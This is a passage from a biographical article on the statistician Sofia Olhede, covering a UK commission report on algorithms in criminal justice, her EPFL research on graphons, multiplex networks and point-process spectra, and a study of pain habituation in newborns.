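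The commissioners held four public hearings, one more than planned, interviewed over 75 experts and read over 82 submissions of evidence. Michael Veale was the lead author of the resulting report, *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019), which set out the findings of the commission as a whole. The commission had narrowed its subject to criminal justice because decisions there affect individuals so seriously. It defined algorithms broadly, including hand-written rules that work like flowcharts as well as machine learning. It examined systems such as maps that forecast where crime will occur, scores for how likely someone is to reoffend, facial recognition, and tools for extracting data from seized phones.

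The commission's most basic finding was that England and Wales had no explicit standards for such systems and little openness about them. Many were still pilots, but the commission thought a team drawn from several disciplines could already assess the technology. It also thought that police facial recognition and certain kinds of phone data extraction lacked a clear and explicit lawful basis, and it wanted the authorities to examine this urgently.

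The commission was equally worried about who makes the decisions built into the software, such as how to balance the risk of missing a dangerous person against the risk of flagging a harmless one. It regarded these choices as policy, often political, and found that contractors and vendors could end up making them out of public view. It accepted that publishing more about a system might help people to game it, but thought this risk was often overstated compared with the loss of trust that secrecy brings.

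It made 30 detailed recommendations in six groups:

| Group | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A national register of algorithmic systems; a code of practice from the ICO; secure access for researchers and journalists; automatic review of any future law that requires or encourages the use of algorithms |
| Data protection | Stronger rights to information about police algorithms; a clear legal test for human involvement in decisions; explicit bans on discrimination |
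| Equality and other duties | A published equality assessment before a public body deploys any consequential system |
| Procurement | No outsourcing of value judgements; a binding code for buyers; built-in means of explaining results |
| Lawfulness | A declared legal basis for every system in advance; strict limits on facial recognition datasets; a stronger Biometrics Commissioner |
| Capacity | Statutory standards for risk scoring; research and training with universities; enough digital forensics expertise within the public sector |

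The commission listed the register first among the proposals in its summary, as a "crucial initial scaffold" for further scrutiny. Each entry would describe a system in a standard format, with any audits for discrimination, the operating procedures and the datasets used to train and test it. The register would include systems that use no personal data. For example, a program that forecasts burglary street by street may need only the times and places of past crimes, so data protection law might not apply to it, even though its forecasts affect the people who live on those streets. For a similar reason, the commission wanted the law to recognise a decision as significant if it affects a group, even when its effect on any one person is small.

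The proposed test for human involvement addresses a gap in the Data Protection Act 2018, whose safeguards on automated decisions cover only those "based solely on automated processing". If an officer approves every score a computer produces, a human formally makes the decision, so the safeguards might not apply even though the score in effect determines the outcome. The commission asked Parliament to specify what kind of human input is enough for a decision not to count as solely automated.

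The commission had less faith in the individual's right to an explanation, which had dominated debate about commercial algorithms. A suspect with little money and shrinking access to legal aid would struggle to challenge a risk score, however well someone explained it. The commission still wanted every system to explain individual results, so that people could judge whether to go to court, but it gave priority to oversight of whole systems by outsiders with the time and skill to test them.

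Much of the plan depended on the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the commission suggested could lead the register and help coordinate researchers' access. The commission also asked the government to give the centre independence and a statutory basis, which it did not yet have. Legal Futures' *Panel urges regulation of algorithms used in criminal justice system* reported that an interactive map of police algorithms across England and Wales accompanied the findings. The map was a modest start on the register and included a Metropolitan Police trial that used crime data to decide where to send officers. The report appeared in 2019, the year Olhede left for Lausanne.

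### Honours and professional service

The International Statistical Institute elected Olhede a member in 2015, according to EPFL. In 2018 she became one of 20 new fellows of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, which elects researchers for distinction in statistics or probability. By then she was director of UCL's Centre for Data Science.

In its citation, the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (2018) honours her first for "seminal contributions to the theory and application of large and heterogeneous networks", and for work on random fields and point processes. A heterogeneous network is one whose nodes differ widely in how they form links, and she and Wolfe designed the network histogram for such networks. A random field is a quantity that varies unpredictably over space, such as sea surface temperature. The citation does not mention wavelets or time series, on which she had built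 her reputation at Imperial. It also credits her with advancing research in data science and with serving the profession through editorial and committee work.

According to the Law Society's profile, Olhede had been on the programme committee of the International Centre for Mathematical Sciences in Edinburgh, which hosts research workshops, since September 2008. She also sat on the London Mathematical Society's committees for research meetings and research policy, and was an associate editor of *Transactions of Mathematics and Its Applications*.

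## The chair at EPFL and research since 2019

The ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, appointed Olhede full professor of statistics at its meeting of 12–13 December 2018. She started on 1 April 2019. EPFL explained the appointment in *Appointment of two Full Professors at SB* (2018), saying that her work on time series, spatial data and networks had influenced oceanography, ecology, neuroscience and finance, and that it expected her to contribute to strategic projects and boost the school's international reputation. At the same meeting, the board promoted Victor Panaretos, who studies data in which each observation is a whole curve.

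Olhede's EPFL page describes her research interest as methods for data with "distributional invariances", meaning changes that leave all the probabilities the same. Examples are shifting a stationary series in time and relabelling the nodes of an exchangeable network, so the phrase covers most of her work since Imperial. She teaches one course on time series and one on the statistical analysis of network data.

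In late 2026 she has four doctoral students: Lorenzo Ferri, Rayan Harfouche, Karl Sawaya and Ali Shahheidar. Anda Skeja finished in 2024, Arthur Verdeyme in 2025 and Charles Dufour in 2026. EPFL's *PhD Position(s)*, the chair's advertisement for a new student from September 2026, proposes work on sets of several networks and on interactions among more than two parties at once. For example, an ordinary network can record an article with five authors only as ten separate pairs.

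### The European Research Council grant

Olhede had won a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council at UCL, in the 2015 call, and CORDIS now gives Lausanne as its host. The project, "Networks in Time and Space", was meant to join the theory of networks to that of random processes. It had four aims:

- model networks that change over time;
- understand how networks grow and decay;
- model and estimate spatial and temporal features of networks;
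- propose new models of spatial structure.

CORDIS lists 26 papers under the grant. Going by their titles, eleven are about networks, seven about processes in space or in space and time, and five about time series. Two others are studies of pain, and the last is the 2018 article on algorithms in society.

The fourth aim is well represented, with several papers on models for spatial point processes. The closest match to the first aim is a 2023 paper by Maria Süveges and Olhede on networks with correlated edge processes. No title mentions growth or decay. Many of the network papers cover other topics, such as comparing networks by counting small patterns in them, or finding anomalies in a country's value-added tax records. Titles are limited evidence, but they suggest that the work on networks and the spatial work proceeded mostly separately and were combined less than promised.

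### Entropy and shapes

All three of Olhede's EPFL graduates worked with her on graphons. Skeja and Olhede (2023), in *Entropy of Exchangeable Random Graphs*, used them to measure how complex a network is. Earlier measures mostly suited networks of fewer than thirty nodes, and many depended on one chosen feature, such as the number of links per node. Skeja and Olhede measured the entropy of the graphon instead. For a pair of nodes with link probability p, the entropy is

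−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

and the graphon's entropy is the average of this over the whole unit square.

A pair that is certain to have a link, or certain not to, adds nothing to the entropy, while a pair with even odds adds the most. Two networks can therefore each have half of all possible links but differ in entropy. If every pair links with probability ½, the entropy is one bit, the maximum. If the network consists of two equal groups with every possible link within them and none between them, the entropy is zero. To estimate the entropy from data, Skeja and Olhede fit a blockmodel, as in the network histogram, and apply the formula to the fitted probabilities. They also derived separate estimators for several standard models, which use what the analyst already knows about the graphon.

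Verdeyme and Olhede modified the histogram in their "stochastic shape model", where blocks in different parts of the grid may share one link probability. A set of blocks with the same probability is called a shape. A histogram with 14 groups has 105 distinct blocks, but if the graphon repeats itself, 27 shapes may describe it adequately, which leaves far fewer probabilities to estimate.

### Decorated graphons

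A graphon cannot represent the kind or strength of a link between two nodes. László Lovász and Balázs Szegedy had extended the theory to cover both. In a decorated graphon, each pair of positions has a probability distribution over a set of labels, or decorations, one of which means "no link". In *Graphon estimation beyond binary edges*, Dufour and Olhede (2024) presented what they believe is the first general method for estimating a decorated graphon from data. They have since revised the paper.

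Take two kinds of link between diseases, a shared gene and a shared symptom. Each pair of diseases then has one of four labels: neither, gene only, symptom only or both. Now take two groups of ten diseases, which give 100 pairs between them, and compare two sets of invented counts:

| | Neither | Gene only | Symptom only | Both | Share with a gene link | Chance of a gene link, given a shared symptom |
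|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30% | 67% |
| Block B | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 30% | 30% |

Separate network histograms of the gene links and the symptom links cannot distinguish A from B, because each gives 30 per cent for both blocks. In B the two kinds of link are independent, since 30 per cent of 30 per cent is 9 per cent. In A they have a correlation of about 0.52, and knowing that two diseases share a symptom more than doubles the chance that they share a gene.

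Dufour and Olhede estimate all four probabilities together. They first turn each label into a row with a 1 in that label's position and 0 elsewhere, so that "symptom only" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). They then choose the grouping of nodes, and the probabilities for each block, to minimise the sum of squared differences from these rows. For a given grouping, the best probabilities are the averages of the rows in each block, which for block A are (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20). As with the network histogram, an exact search is infeasible, so their program finds a good grouping that may not be the best. It sets the group size by applying Olhede and Wolfe's rule to the probability of each label.

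The error bound separates two difficulties. If the true model has k groups and L labels, there are s = k(k + 1)/2 distinct blocks, and the average squared error for n nodes is at most a constant times

sL/n² + (log s)/n.

The first term is the error from estimating the probabilities, and the second is the error from sorting the nodes. The number of labels affects only the first. With 1,000 nodes, 20 groups and 4 labels, the terms are about 0.0008 and 0.005, so sorting is the larger source of error, as it is for ordinary networks. But d kinds of link make 2^d labels, so ten kinds make 1,024 labels and raise the first term to about 0.2.

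For a smooth decorated graphon that is not a blockmodel, the bound is of order L/n + (log n)/n. With a fixed number of labels, the bound shrinks as fast as Gao, Lu and Zhou's optimal rate for ordinary graphons. In simulations with four labels and between 500 and 5,000 nodes, the errors fell at the predicted rates, whether or not the two kinds of link were independent.

Estimation takes more data when links have weights. Dufour and Olhede scale the weights to lie between 0 and 1, sort them into bins, and treat each bin as a label, with a separate label for absent links. For 5,000 nodes and a smooth graphon, their formulas give 39 groups and 12 bins. The error, measured as the area between the true and estimated cumulative distributions of the weights, shrinks only as n^(−2/7), so halving it takes about eleven times as many nodes. They leave open whether a better method could avoid this slow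 rate.

The real data are a network of 779 diseases, with links for shared genes and shared symptoms. The links in the original data have weights, but of about 303,000 possible pairs, only 130 have a weight above 1 in the gene layer and 330 in the symptom layer. Dufour and Olhede therefore recorded only whether a link was present. This was sensible, but only simulations support the method for weighted links.

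The estimated correlation between the two layers was mostly positive. Some groups also make medical sense. One contains rheumatoid arthritis, multiple sclerosis and ulcerative colitis, and another contains several hereditary cancer syndromes. Dufour and Olhede then tested whether symptoms could help predict missing genetic links, which are expensive to discover. They picked 5 per cent of the diseases at random, hid about half of their links, fitted the model, and restored the symptom information before predicting the hidden gene links. They scored the predictions by the chance that a real link ranks above a non-link, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Their model averaged 0.746 over 100 repetitions, compared with 0.635 for a graphon fitted to the gene layer alone.

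The standard deviations were 0.074 and 0.079, so the gain is fairly large compared with the variation between repetitions. However, only one of the two methods had the symptom data. The experiment shows that symptoms carry information about shared genes and that the decorated graphon can use this information. A stricter test would compare the decorated graphon with another method that has access to both layers.

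### Multiplex networks in 2025 and 2026

A multiplex network, in which several kinds of link join the same nodes, is a special case of a decorated network, and recent papers have treated it that way. In *Multiplexons*, Ganguly and Bhattacharya (2025) worked out the limit of such a network as it grows. With r kinds of link, the limit consists of 2^r − 1 graphons, one for every combination of layers. Two layers therefore give three graphons, one for each layer and one for the links they have in common. The third is needed because the first two do not determine it, as blocks A and B show. Ganguly and Bhattacharya's examples include the marriage and business alliances of fifteenth-century Florentine families. They derive the limit's main properties from the theory of decorated graphs, whereas Dufour and Olhede sought to estimate the limit from one observed network.

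In *Dependencies in Multiplex Networks*, Sawaya and Olhede (2026) also start from the decorated graph and estimate the same 2^r − 1 graphons, but they extend the multiplex form of the network histogram to use motifs as well as links. A motif is a small pattern such as a triangle. If three people are all friends and also all colleagues, the same triangle occurs in both layers, which Sawaya and Olhede call a cross-layer motif. Two networks can have the same density of links but very different numbers of triangles, so motifs reveal structure that link counts don't show.

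Using the counts in a test requires knowing how much they vary by chance. A normal distribution often describes this variation, but it can fail when the expected number of copies of the motif containing a node is the same for every node, because the count then has an additional random component that is not normal. Sawaya and Olhede derived the joint distribution of the counts for both situations, including networks that mix the two kinds of layer. They used it to build confidence intervals and a test of whether two layers have similar structure. They also proposed a block-by-block test of whether the layers are independent. In block A, such a test would compare the 20 pairs that have both links with the nine that independence predicts.

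Olhede presented the work on decorated graphs in an invited session at the Joint Statistical Meetings on 6 August 2025. The theory still assumes that the average number of links per node grows in proportion to the network's size, which is unrealistic for most large networks. Like the ordinary graphon model, it also does not account for links that affect one another.

### The spectrum of a point pattern

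Olhede's other main subject since 2019 has been the point process. Like a time series, a point pattern has a spectrum, but with wave number, in cycles per metre, in place of frequency. Maurice Bartlett defined this spectrum in 1964, but the practical side remained undeveloped. In *What is the Fourier Transform of a Spatial Point Process?* (2020), Rajala, Olhede and Murrell complained that statisticians did not know what to compute.

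Suppose a stationary pattern has λ points per unit area on average, and let ρ(z) be the density of pairs of points separated by the displacement z. The spectrum at wave number w is

f(w) = λ + ∫ [ρ(z) − λ²] e^(−2πi w·z) dz.

If the points fall completely at random, ρ(z) equals λ² everywhere and the spectrum is flat at λ. Clustering raises the spectrum near w = 0, and repulsion between points lowers it there.

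To estimate the spectrum, one adds up a wave over the observed points:

J(w) = Σ h(x) e^(−2πi w·x).

Here h is a taper, a weight that usually fades towards the edge of the plot. The squared size of J is the periodogram. The average of J is λH(w), where H is the Fourier transform of the taper, and this adds an unwanted term, λ²|H(w)|², to the periodogram. The term reflects the number of points and the shape of the plot, not how the points are arranged.

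The extra term can be much larger than the spectrum itself. In a plot of 100 by 100 metres with 100 trees placed completely at random, λ is 0.01 and the true spectrum is 0.01 everywhere. Without a taper, the extra term close to w = 0 is λ² times the area, which is 1, or a hundred times the spectrum. At one cycle per 200 metres along one side of the plot, it is still forty times the spectrum. Clustering also produces a hump near zero, so an analyst could easily see clusters in a forest that has none.

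Without a taper, the term vanishes at wave numbers that fit a whole number of cycles into the plot, but that restricts the analyst to a coarse grid. Rajala and colleagues instead subtract the unwanted part before squaring:

Ĩ(w) = |J(w) − λ̂H(w)|²,

where λ̂ is the number of points divided by the area. This is much like subtracting the mean from a time series. One could also square first and subtract afterwards, but the result might then be negative, which a spectrum cannot be. Neither version can estimate the spectrum at exactly w = 0.

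Unlike the debiased Whittle likelihood, this method does not have to account for aliasing, because points in a forest can be any distance apart and there is no fixed spacing to hide rapid variation. However, the method cannot use the fast Fourier transform, which needs regular spacing. To reduce noise, Rajala and colleagues average over several orthogonal tapers, as Olhede and Walden had done with wavelets.

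They tested the method on simulated patterns with 25 to 800 points on average, running each case 1,000 times. With nine tapers, the correction removed these shares of the bias:

| Pattern | 25 points | 50 points | 100 points | 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly regular | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Completely random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Many small clusters | 89% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
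| Few large clusters | 35% | 86% | 98% | 100% |

The one poor result was for patterns with a few large clusters and 25 points, which is probably too little data for any method. Nine tapers also reduced the variance by about 90 per cent compared with the plain periodogram, without noticeably increasing the bias. Thirty-six tapers smoothed too much, especially in small samples and clustered patterns.

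Many analysts assume that a pattern looks the same in every direction and want a single curve to describe it. Rajala and colleagues compared averaging the corrected periodogram over directions with computing the curve directly from the distances between points. Averaging had the smaller overall error for every type of pattern, although the direct method was usually less biased for patterns that were not random. The comparison gave averaging some advantage, because they used the best amount of smoothing for each case, which an analyst with real data would not know.

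The theory was harder to complete than the simulations. Exact formulas for the variance are manageable only when the points are completely random, which is the least interesting case, and Rajala and colleagues called falling back on it "quite disappointing". For other patterns, they rely on J being approximately normal in a large plot. *Fourier analysis of spatial point processes* (2024) extends the theory by adapting tools for irregularly spaced measurements, under new assumptions that hold for four widely used models.

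Rajala and colleagues name forest ecology first among the applications, but they analyse only simulated patterns in the 2022 revision of their paper. Jake Grainger joined as an author for the version published in 2023. The four authors also wrote a paper that year on visualising the wave numbers in a point pattern.

### Repeated pain in newborn babies

Olhede had worked at UCL with the neuroscientists Lorenzo Fabrizi and Maria Fitzgerald on how young rats' brains respond to pain, and the collaboration continued after her move. In *A developmental shift in habituation to pain in human neonates*, Rupawala, Bucsea and colleagues (2023) asked whether babies get used to repeated pain, as adults do when it is moderate and unavoidable. Premature babies undergo many painful procedures, and nobody knew whether they could adapt in the same way.

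Hospitals take blood from newborns by pricking the heel, and sometimes the first prick yields too little. According to Newswise's *Preterm babies do not habituate to repeated pain*, which carries UCL's press release, the study included 20 infants at University College London Hospitals who needed a second prick, three to 18 minutes after the first. The researchers did not inflict any additional pain. Ten of the infants were premature and less than 35 weeks from the start of the mother's last menstrual cycle. The other ten had reached term age, though three had been born early. The median time since birth was 14 days in the premature group and 10 days in the other, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from maturity than from time outside the womb.

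The team recorded brain activity, heart rate, facial expression and the reflex that pulls the leg away. Much of the statistical work was on the brain recordings. An electroencephalogram measures voltage at many points on the scalp, many times a second. The researchers reduced these measurements to a sequence of "microstates", typical maps of voltage across the scalp that each last a short while. They could then compare which maps appeared after each prick, how strongly and for how long.

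An earlier conference abstract, Rupawala, Bucsea and colleagues' *Cortical microstate analysis reveals central nervous system modulation of responses…* (2022), reports 21 infants, one more than the press release, and lists Olhede under both UCL and EPFL. Six microstates explained over 85 per cent of the response in the term infants, and five did so in the premature infants. After the second prick, the term infants had a weaker earliest microstate (p = 0.016), leg reflex (p < 0.001), heart rate response (p = 0.022) and facial expression (p = 0.002). The premature infants showed no significant change in any of these.

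Later in the response, about 0.7 to 0.9 seconds after the prick, both groups showed different microstates for the first and second pricks. The premature brain therefore seems to register that something has changed, even though its initial reaction is just as strong. Rupawala and colleagues conclude that habituation to pain develops over what would be the last three months of pregnancy.

The result for the term infants is fairly convincing, since four measures agree. The evidence that premature infants do not habituate is weaker. The study included only ten of them, so it could easily have missed a moderate decrease, and the abstract reports separate tests for each group instead of a direct test of the difference. Judith Meek, a consultant neonatologist and co-author, concluded that clinicians should do their best to protect premature babies from repeated pain, advice that does not depend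 on whether they habituate.
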